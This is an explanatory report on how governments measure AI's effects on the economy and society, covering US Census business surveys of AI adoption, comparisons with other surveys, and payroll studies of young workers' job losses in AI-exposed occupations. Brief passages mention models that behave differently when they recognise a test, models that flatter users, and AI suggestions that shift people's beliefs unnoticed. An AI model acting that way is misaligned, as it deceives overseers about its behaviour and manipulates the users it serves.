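# Government monitoring of AI's economic and social effects

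## What effects monitoring is and how it differs from testing models

Effects monitoring means measuring what artificial intelligence (AI) does to people, firms and institutions once it is in use. Examples include a statistics office asking companies whether they use AI and a government laboratory studying whether people come to depend on chatbots. In model testing, researchers examine the AI model itself for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually shortly before or after its release. Governments have so far relied mostly on testing, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop observed in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). They argued that tests before release cannot fully predict a system's effects on society, because the risk depends on how people and organisations use it.

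### One chatbot, examined twice

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers medical questions. Before launch, testers give it exam questions, try to trick it into explaining how to make a nerve agent, and check whether it behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. They learn what the chatbot can do under conditions they thought of. People who monitor effects start later and look at the users, because examining the model can't tell them whether patients put off seeing a doctor or acted on bad advice, or whether clinics that bought the chatbot stopped hiring receptionists.

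There is evidence that testing models and monitoring their effects can give different results in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between test scores and behaviour in the world. In one study it cites, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as their more reliable counterparts.

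A better benchmark might have caught those errors, but testing the model can't reveal some other effects, however good the test. Bengio and colleagues also report a clinical study of doctors who used AI to help find tumours. Three months after the AI was introduced, the doctors' ability to find tumours without it had dropped by about 6%, though the software may have worked perfectly throughout.

Effects monitoring and model testing can overlap. If volunteers talk to an unreleased chatbot and researchers record how their opinions shift, the study happens before release, like a model test, but measures an effect on people. Stein and colleagues divide what governments might learn after release into three kinds of information: which industries build AI models into their products, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents follow. Effects monitoring mainly concerns impacts,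 but these are hard to interpret without knowing who was using what. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) keeps the same three categories and adds that better analysis of impacts will require sustained funding and cooperation between disciplines.

### Alignment and the easy world

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Some writers use the word more broadly. In Bengio and colleagues' glossary, the intentions may also be those of a community or of society as a whole, so an AI that put half a town out of work might count as misaligned by definition. The narrower meaning is more useful for thinking about monitoring because it distinguishes an AI that fails to do what its developers and users intend from one that does what they intend but harms other people.

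The easy world is a possible future in which alignment needs only ordinary engineering effort. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), from the AI developer Anthropic, contains an early description of it, as the "optimistic" end of a range of scenarios that extends to alignment being impossible. In the optimistic scenario, the methods of 2023 are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly, and Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written list of principles. Anthropic still expected trouble in this world from toxic output, deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts of power between nations. It called on AI laboratories, universities and civil society, but not governments, to do the research that would limit such harms.

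The company warned that a world in which alignment is impossible might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist. Nobody can yet be confident that we live in the easy world, so this report assumes it only to work out what a state would still need to know.

An AI system can cause harm even when it works as intended, mostly because the people it harms are often not the people who give it instructions. For example, a firm might use an AI system to answer customers' letters. The system answers them well, and a clerk loses a job. Bengio and colleagues treat harm to third parties as a market failure, because a developer that does not pay for the harm has less reason than society does to reduce it.

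AI can also sway people's beliefs while doing exactly what its operator wants. In an experiment in their review, 1,506 people spent about five minutes writing about social media with AI suggestions that favored one side. Their own beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the slant. An assistant of this kind can sway voters in the same way.

In the case of the doctors and their tumours, the same person benefits at first and loses out later. Someone who asks for help today gets it, but finds in three months that they have come to rely on it too much.

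### Four instruments

Surveys are the simplest way to find out who uses AI. An agency asks a sample of firms or people whether they used AI for a given purpose in a given period, and the share who answer yes is the adoption rate. Researchers can also compare technologies over time by asking similar questions about each. Bengio and colleagues use nationally representative surveys to show that AI has spread through the United States faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But survey results depend on what respondents know and will admit. A manager, for example, may not know that half the staff draft emails with a chatbot. Even an accurate adoption rate also doesn't measure the effects of adoption.

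Administrative records are data that a state collects to run itself, such as payroll tax returns and claims for unemployment benefit. They cover very large populations and do not rely on people's memory, so they are good for tracking jobs and pay. They were not designed to record AI use, so researchers often estimate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do, and compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones. Bengio and colleagues cite one estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed. Exposure does not show that AI is doing the work, and an exposed worker may become more productive and better paid. Most studies use exposure measures, according to the same review, because data on actual use by occupation are scarce, particularly outside the United States.

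Randomised experiments can establish cause because researchers assign people by lottery to use AI or do without it, so any later difference between the groups, beyond what luck would produce, must come from the AI. But the conditions can be artificial. In the figures that Bengio and colleagues collected, productivity gains usually run from 20% to 60% in controlled studies, and from 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. Experiments can also fail to capture effects that spread across the economy. If every firm in a country cuts staff because of AI, wages may fall for the comparison group too, and comparing the two groups will not reveal that fall.

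Usage data are AI companies' records of what their systems are used for, shared in aggregated form. They show what people did rather than what they remember doing, and they can identify groups too small for an ordinary survey. OpenAI, for example, found that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users at about 700 million, which would make that group roughly a million people. But the company decides what counts as a sign of attachment, and outsiders cannot easily check. The data also don't show what happens to users outside the chat, such as whether they later lose a friend or a job.

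Such data is hard to get. Stein and colleagues point out that users expect privacy and that competitors could use figures on AI use by industry to find gaps in the market. Models that anyone can download and run on private hardware may leave no central record of their use. Stein and colleagues propose combining several sources to offset the weaknesses of each, for instance by comparing AI use in each region with that region's economic results. This initially gives only a correlation, since prosperous regions may adopt AI sooner.

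### How states came to be asked

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) was an early and full statement of the idea that states should do this work. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, a company that such monitoring would cover. Whittlestone and Clark complained that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard, although both technologies had been in development for years. They wrote that governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had nothing comparable for AI. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to reveal changes.

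Whittlestone and Clark's leading example was the 2018 audit Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial computer vision systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM updated its system in response. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to collect this kind of information continuously rather than through one-off audits.

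That example is closer to model testing than to effects monitoring, as is much of the paper, which deals at length with benchmarks, research publications and computing power. The paper covers effects mainly in its suggested pilot projects. Governments might track the use of AI for economically relevant tasks to see how jobs change, follow adoption by sector, and keep a national record of concrete harms. The pair thought a single body of expertise should cover both capabilities and impacts, with its core inside government. They argued that in-house staff would fit the work to policy and could advise other departments on fast-moving technology.

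Early proposals would have had governments study only what any ordinary customer could see, with no privileged view of a company's information. Later proposals went further. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) asked which gaps in monitoring the British government was well placed to fill, and the institute has also argued that governments mostly do not know whether their own courts and utility companies use AI. By 2024, Stein and colleagues were listing figures for governments to ask companies for, including the number of users, use by industry and region, and the purpose of user requests.

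The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents this thinking to governments, whose mandate at the 2023 AI Safety Summit led to the report. It makes no policy recommendations, but it lists things policymakers "can" do. To track effects on work, they can monitor AI adoption rates, changes in employment and wages across occupations, and shifts in the skills that employers ask for. Bengio and colleagues add that data on how adoption affects jobs and pay, collected after AI systems are released, would improve forecasts. They are much less specific about persuasion and dependence, and mainly describe what is missing, such as long-term studies and access to real conversations. They use the term "ecosystem monitoring" for studying the real-world uses and impacts of AI, but the technical tools they list under it, such as watermarks, trace models and their output rather than measure effects on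 people.

### Four questions for every case

A monitoring project can be well run and still be a poor use of public money or scarce expertise. Four questions help to tell:

1. Would the harm occur with aligned AI?
2. Would anyone else measure it?
3. Can the method attribute it to AI?
4. Does the result reach someone who can act on it?

Job losses are fairly clearly not a failure of alignment, because the employer wanted the work automated. Dependence on AI is harder to classify. Training on human ratings can teach a model to flatter users, an alignment failure that better engineering might reduce. But a companion app tuned to keep people talking does what its developer intended, though perhaps not what its user wants. Harms like this may shrink, but not disappear, if alignment turns out to be easy.

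The additionality of government monitoring is what it adds beyond what companies, universities or others would have done anyway. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments stayed out, private money would fund measurement suited to narrow commercial interests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, makes a similar case in *Navigating the uncharted*, which describes government as studying questions in ways that "may not otherwise happen". Additionality has to be shown case by case. It is plausible where the work needs legal powers or confidential records, but less obvious elsewhere, now that several AI companies publish usage data and academics produce many of the best-known studies.

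Attribution means showing that AI, rather than something else happening at the same time, caused a change. Some studies find more loneliness among heavy users of companion chatbots, but people who are already vulnerable also tend to use AI more, so heavy use may be a cause or a result of loneliness. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition. Similarly, a firm that lays off workers in the year it buys an AI system may have done so because it was short of orders.

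Even a sound finding can fail to lead to action. Whittlestone and Clark thought their own proposal would most naturally fail if the "measurement body" lacked links to the right parts of government, and they advised starting with small projects that a named policy team had asked for. Medicine offers a working model. The US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' observations with population data on a drug's effects, and it can then require a new warning label or take the drug off the market. Few of AI's social effects fall under an authority with such direct powers. A labour ministry that learns which workers are losing out can pay to retrain them, but Bengio and colleagues report that studies of retraining show mixed results.

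## The US Census Bureau's survey of business AI use

The United States government counts the businesses that use AI mainly through the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a short questionnaire that the Census Bureau sends to companies throughout the year. Most of the questions are about topics such as revenue, hours worked and prices. The Bureau added questions about AI in September 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, and has since reworded the main one twice.

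### How the survey works

The survey's sample contains about 1.2 million businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The Bureau divides them into six panels of roughly 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. Answering takes about nine minutes. The sample represents employers of all sizes outside farming, but leaves out self-employed people without employees.

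Because the panels take turns, consecutive readings come from different firms, and small changes between them mean little. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running table of the Census results, shows the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI going from 21.6% to 18.6% and back to 21.8% in three consecutive readings in early 2026. It is unlikely that clinics stopped using AI for two weeks. Analysts usually average several readings to smooth out such swings.

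Only about one business in ten replies to the survey. About 117,000 businesses responded to a supplement with a longer set of questions about AI, which the Bureau ran between November 2025 and February 2026 (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Statisticians can adjust for known differences, such as the size and industry of the firms that reply, but they can't easily tell whether owners who are too busy to respond are also too busy to try new software.

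The Bureau gets enough replies to publish separate figures for states, the 25 largest metropolitan areas, industries and sizes of firm. Companies and academics also measure AI adoption, but a typical survey of executives has about a thousand respondents, too few for such detailed breakdowns. This detail is the best argument that the Bureau produces something others would not have.

### Three versions of one question

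The survey originally asked whether, in the last two weeks, the business had used "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services". The form gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The phrase about goods and services was meant to separate serious use from simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The share of businesses answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, as the economist Tabarrok notes in *AI and Employment* (2026).

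On 17 November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording of its AI-use question from "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions". It kept the two-week window and the examples. The share of businesses answering yes went to about 18% almost immediately.

Most of that jump came from the change in wording, not from growth in AI use. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements, but no AI to bake its bread, should have answered no in September and yes in December. The size of the jump also points to the wording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares adoption surveys, reports that the old series rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. The new question added about eight points within weeks, equal to two years' growth at the old pace.

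Differences in the jump between industries also fit this explanation. In manufacturing, the reported rate rose by 159%, from roughly 5% to 12%. In professional services, such as law and consulting, it rose by 47%, from roughly 23% to 33%. Factories probably use AI more in their offices than on their production lines, so the old question missed much of their use, whereas a consultant who wrote a document with AI was already using it to produce a service. Some of the increase may be real growth, but the published series do not overlap, so its share cannot be determined.

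The old question had already caused some confusion. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data in which AI use at large companies appeared to fall from around 14% to 12%. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison found that AI use under the broader question rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October among firms with at least 250 employees.

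Willison also found that the Bureau had changed the question again. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because President Donald Trump renamed the technology in an executive order. The examples are also new and include SI-powered data analysis and virtual SI agents for customer service.

The renaming has so far had little visible effect on the main figure. In Kent Applied's table, the share of businesses answering yes was 24.6% in the last reading before the change, 24.2% in the next, and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. But 13.9% of businesses now answer that they do not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), compared with the 10% to 11% that Allen reported for late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.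 Managers may also be less sure what counts as using AI, now that so much ordinary office software includes it. Whatever the cause, the Bureau changed a three-year-old question for reasons unrelated to measurement, which is a risk of leaving the count to a government.

### Which firms say yes

From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of businesses reported using AI, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. Over that period the U.S. Census Bureau found an increase among firms with at least 20 employees, but no significant change among smaller ones. Willison's averages of six readings, ending in early October 2026, give the following picture by size:

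| Number of employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

Large firms are more likely to answer yes because of how the question is designed. One marketing team with a chatbot is enough for a company of 5,000 people to answer yes, even if AI matters little to the business as a whole. The smallest firms answer yes slightly more often than those just above them in size. Allen points to earlier research in which younger firms, which also tend to be small, were active users of AI.

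AI use varies at least as widely between industries. In early May 2026, the Bureau put it at 19.8% nationally, 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, and 33.9% in finance and insurance. It was about 14% in retail. In hotels and restaurants, it was about 8% at the end of 2025.

### Eighteen per cent of firms, 32 per cent of jobs

All of these figures count each firm equally, whether it is a hospital chain or a flower shop. Data from the AI supplement can also be weighted by the number of people each firm employs. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the figure at 32% when weighted by employment.

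A hypothetical town with 50 firms and 1,000 workers shows how both numbers can be true. Forty-eight of the firms have ten workers each, and eight of these use AI. The other two are a large warehouse company that uses AI and a large meat-packing plant that does not.

| | Workers per firm | Firms using AI | Workers at firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 small firms | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Warehouse company | 240 | 1 | 240 |
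| Meat-packing plant | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole town** | | **9 of 50 (18%)** | **320 of 1,000 (32%)** |

The weighted figure of 32% is the share of people whose employer uses AI somewhere in the business. It does not mean that 320 people in the town use AI. If only the warehouse's planning department uses it, all 240 of the company's workers still count, even though most of them have never used it.

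The same gap existed before chatbots were widely used. *AI Adoption in America* (2023), a Census working paper based on a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms, found that fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies, but that the employment-weighted rate was just over 18%. Anyone quoting an adoption rate should therefore say whether it is weighted by employment. A government estimating how many businesses might need advice on AI should count firms, while the weighted rate is a better, though still rough, measure for questions about the workforce.

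### Why other surveys find much more AI

In a review of 16 surveys cited by Allen, estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. Allen also compares BTOS with two other surveys for late 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey asks 5,000 to 6,000 individuals each quarter, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Generative AI means systems that create text, images, audio or video on request. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asked 1,032 business executives which of seven AI technologies their firms used. One of the seven was text generation with large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

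| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | A representative of the business | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
| BTOS supplement, weighted | A representative of the business | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
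| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses any of the seven technologies | 78% |

Allen thinks the differences probably come mainly from who is in each sample and what is being counted. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of the workforce. BTOS roughly matches the population of firms, so nearly 90% of its respondents come from firms with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 38% in the Atlanta survey. A random sample of workers likewise includes many people from large firms, where AI is more common.

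The supplement that the Census Bureau published a month after Allen's note suggests that firm size explains less than this account implies. Weighting its responses by employment raises the BTOS result from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 37% told the Bureau in spring 2026 that they used AI. Something else must explain the rest of the gap between the Census and Atlanta survey figures.

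Wording is a likely explanation. Executives in the Atlanta survey saw a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and a list may remind people of uses that a single general question does not. Allen adds that BTOS respondents may still take the Census question to mean substantial use, even after the rewording. On that reading, someone who had only asked a chatbot for one office party recipe would reasonably answer no.

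Who fills in the form also matters. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. According to Allen's summary, they argue that executives are best placed to know. But executives may feel pressure to present their companies as modern, which would lead them to overstate AI use. Workers have sometimes had a motive to understate it, because they were using chatbots without telling their managers.

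The supplement contains a hint of such unofficial use. In it, 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, but 23% said that their workers used it for tasks. Weighted by employment, the second figure rises to 41%. The Real-Time Population Survey's figure is also 41%, but the match is a coincidence, because the Census figure includes everybody at a firm where someone uses AI, while the population survey's includes only the users themselves. Both could be exactly right only if practically everyone at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. More probably, some firms don't know that their staff use AI or don't think it worth reporting.

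Payment records provide yet another estimate. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which draws on data from the corporate card company Ramp, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Payment records are better evidence than managers' recollections, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and the records miss the use of free chatbots.

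Allen advises choosing the survey according to the question. BTOS gives the best estimate of the share of businesses using AI, the Real-Time Population Survey gives the best estimate of the share of workers using it, and the Atlanta survey sets an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work.

### How Europe and Canada ask

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys enterprises with at least ten employees every year. The survey lists AI technologies, such as software that analyses text, recognises speech or generates written language, and counts an enterprise as a user if it has at least one of them. By that measure, 20.0% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024.

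Statistics Canada's question is closer to the original American one, but it covers the past 12 months. The agency asks businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or delivering services. In the second quarter of 2025, 12.2% said yes, twice the share of a year earlier.

Differences in survey design make it hard to compare Europe's much higher rate with those of Canada and the United States, where the old series stood at about 10% in 2025. Eurostat excludes the smallest firms and prompts respondents with a list, both of which tend to raise the figure. Its 12-month window also counts firms that tried AI earlier in the year and then stopped, which a two-week window misses. A change of a few words nearly doubled the American rate, so a difference of eight or ten points between countries with different questionnaires is very weak evidence of which uses more AI. The trend within each country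 is more informative, as long as the question stays the same.

### Can firms predict their own use?

BTOS also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI during the next six months. Highfill and Samuels, economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US gross domestic product (GDP), tested these forecasts in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. They compared the share of businesses expecting to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later.

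The researchers found what they call a learning curve in firms' predictions of their AI use. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to the trade publication TechInformed. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how much their AI use would grow.

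On average, the forecasts came within two percentage points of actual use, though the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* adds that accuracy varied greatly between industries. An error of two points is reasonable when a fifth of firms use AI, but it was large in 2023, when fewer than one in twenty did. The comparison also uses totals, in which individual firms' errors can cancel out. If a hundred firms plan to adopt AI and don't, while a hundred others adopt it without having planned to, the national forecast will match actual use even though two hundred firms predicted wrongly.

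The forecast may still give governments early warning that adoption in an industry is about to speed up, but it is less useful for predicting the effects of adoption. Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with later changes in their industries' output and inputs. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. But where firms had wanted to automate work, there was no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to growth. The data were too coarse to show whether the automation had failed or its effects were hidden by averaging across a whole industry.

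### What a yes leaves out

A firm that answers yes may have rebuilt its customer service around AI, or its owner may have used a chatbot to edit one letter. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) lists the number of users and what firms and workers use AI for among the basic facts that researchers need. The supplement provides some of this information about uses. It covers 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer, most often in sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, well above the shares for searching for information or analysing documents.

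AI use looks even more modest when measured by time spent. Only 12% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI every day in the previous week, less than a third of those who used it at all. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who include economists at two Federal Reserve banks, likewise found in their survey that adoption was widespread but shallow. AI companies' records could show depth of use more directly, but BTOS does not collect them.

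The Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to Tabarrok. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they rely on managers to judge what caused a change in their own workforce. They also count firms rather than jobs, so an employer that cuts 3,000 jobs has the same weight as a shop that lets one assistant go. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions were more likely to report cuts, a difference that a national average doesn't show. BTOS does not follow workers, so it can't show what happened to those who left or were never hired.

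Managers' impressions of productivity also need caution, because Baslandze and colleagues found that measured gains lagged behind the improvements executives perceived. In a 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues judged AI's effect on economy-wide productivity to be small so far. They thought the recent pickup in productivity growth had mostly begun before generative AI spread.

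The gap between AI adoption and its economic effect is clearest in GDP figures. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main public model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output, accounted for about one percentage point of that. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman estimated that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the extra household spending caused by higher share prices.

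None of that 0.6% comes from businesses using AI, because Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation, calling the signs of them "debatable and not large". So in the same season that a quarter of American businesses reported using AI, its clearest contribution to GDP came from data center construction and the stock market.

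## US attempts to detect job losses caused by AI

Payroll records show when an employer has fewer workers, but not whether AI is the reason. American researchers therefore look for displacement (the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because AI does the work) by checking whether employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind employment elsewhere. Since 2025 they have found fairly consistent signs that young people are struggling to get into the most exposed occupations. They have not found losses across the whole workforce, and they disagree about how much of young workers' difficulty is caused by AI.

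### Scoring jobs and comparing them

The scoring usually starts from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Researchers rate every task by how much AI could help with it and combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. A common scale, published by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors in 2024, is based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes (McClure 2026, *Graduation Disruption*, a blog post on the Census Bureau's data). If AI could do that for eight of a bookkeeper's ten tasks but only one of a roofer's ten, a simple version of the scale would give the bookkeeper 0.8 and the roofer 0.1. A trainee bookkeeper gets the same score as one with thirty years' experience, because O*NET describes the occupation as a whole.

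Researchers then rank the occupations, split them into more and less exposed groups, and compare how employment changed in each. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. In the formula below, E is employment in the exposed group, C is employment in the comparison group, and 0 and 1 stand for the dates before and after AI arrived:

Effect = (E₁ − E₀) / E₀ − (C₁ − C₀) / C₀

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, made this comparison for American workers aged 22 to 25. Their more exposed group is the top two fifths of occupations, and the less exposed group is the rest. If each group starts with 1,000 workers, their results look like this:

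| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 1,000 | 890 | −11% |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

The exposed group shrank by 11% while the other grew by 10%, so the effect is −21 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer to express it as a shortfall. The exposed group would have reached 1,100 if it had kept pace with the other, and its actual level of 890 is 19% below that.

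The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession that cuts all hiring by the same proportion. The remaining difference is the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the groups moved together before AI arrived. They also look at older workers in the same occupations. If a fall in demand for software were the cause, programmers aged 45 should have lost jobs along with those aged 23.

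The gap can overstate job losses when people take jobs in less exposed occupations instead of more exposed ones. Suppose each group would have had 1,000 workers, but 100 would-be programmers take shop jobs instead. The exposed group shrinks by 10% and the comparison group grows by 10%, so the formula gives −20 points although everyone has a job. The real figures are somewhat similar, since total employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. However, employment in the less exposed occupations grew by between 5% and 16% in every age group, so the 10% growth among young workers can be explained without an influx of would-be programmers.

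In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the unemployment rate, released a scale called *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). It groups occupations by their exposure relative to one another, according to California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which is working to combine such measures with the state's employment data. A common official scale should make studies easier to compare, because academics now choose from at least half a dozen scales. But BLS warns against reading too much into its categories. As TechInformed reports, they do not distinguish work that AI would take over from work it would help people do, and BLS does not offer them as forecasts of employment, pay or the replacement of workers.

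The ten-year employment projections that BLS released at the same time illustrate the warning. BLS expects employment in computer and mathematical occupations, which include some of the jobs most exposed to AI, to grow by 7%, compared with almost 4% for all occupations. It expects the number of data scientists to grow by 35%, partly because of demand for AI systems.

### The Stanford payroll study

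The best-known study of this kind is "Canaries", which first appeared in August 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. ADP derives workers' occupations from the job titles in its payroll records. Titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the researchers filled the gaps where they could from the same worker's records in other months.

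Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The marked decline was among the youngest workers, who make up less than a tenth of the sample. In November 2022, 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. An 11% fall in that group removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, so a large problem for new entrants can barely show in national totals.

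The decline came from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers in exposed occupations lost or left their jobs fell at least as much as it did in other occupations. Many of the people affected were therefore never hired for the jobs, so layoff counts do not include them. New graduates who have never worked also usually cannot claim unemployment benefits.

Press reports of the study can exaggerate how fast the gap has grown. The first version gave a relative decline of 13% and the latest version gives 19%, but the researchers changed their headline measure in between. The 13% came from a statistical model that allowed for shocks to individual firms, while the 19% is the simple shortfall in the worked example. Under the new measure, the original figure would have been 15%, so the gap widened by four percentage points in about a year.

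To look for a mechanism, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic that separate conversations in which Claude does a task for the user from those in which it helps the user do it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. A standard step up this automation scale was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, and the association weakened with age. Young workers' employment showed no such decline in occupations where people more often use Claude for help, although this pattern is less clear in newer usage data. Usage data are better evidence than a score of what AI could do, but these cover only one company's customers and rely on Claude to classify their conversations.

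ADP's clients are also larger than American employers in general, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. When the Stanford team repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 13.2 percentage points to 2.2 for 2022 to 2024. The margin of error for the survey result ranged from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

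The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ in education, health and public administration. Some of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's revised estimates of migration, which changed the survey's weights in 2024. Even so, the 19% figure comes from ADP's clients, and applying it to the whole country would probably overstate the decline.

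Government payroll records give firmer support for the general pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used records that match workers to employers to compare industries within each state. In the fifth of state-industry groups most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. As in the Stanford study, most of the decline came from reduced hiring, and the pattern held across most sectors. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this was because the workforce had shrunk. If a firm used to hire 20 young people a year into a team of 100 and now hires 16 into a team of 80, its hiring rate is still 20%.

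### The Census Bureau's study of graduates

In September 2026 the Census Bureau published *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren 2026), which groups people by degree instead of occupation. If a computer science graduate works as a barista, occupational data list only a barista, with no link to the software industry. Grouping by degree still counts that person among computer science graduates.

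Orr and colleagues first scored each college major's exposure to AI, using American Community Survey data on the jobs its recent graduates had taken before AI tools spread. If 60% of a major's graduates had become programmers, with an exposure score of 0.8, and 40% had become teachers, with a score of 0.3, the major would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.60. The researchers then kept the scores fixed, so that graduates who took different kinds of jobs after ChatGPT's release could not alter which majors counted as exposed.

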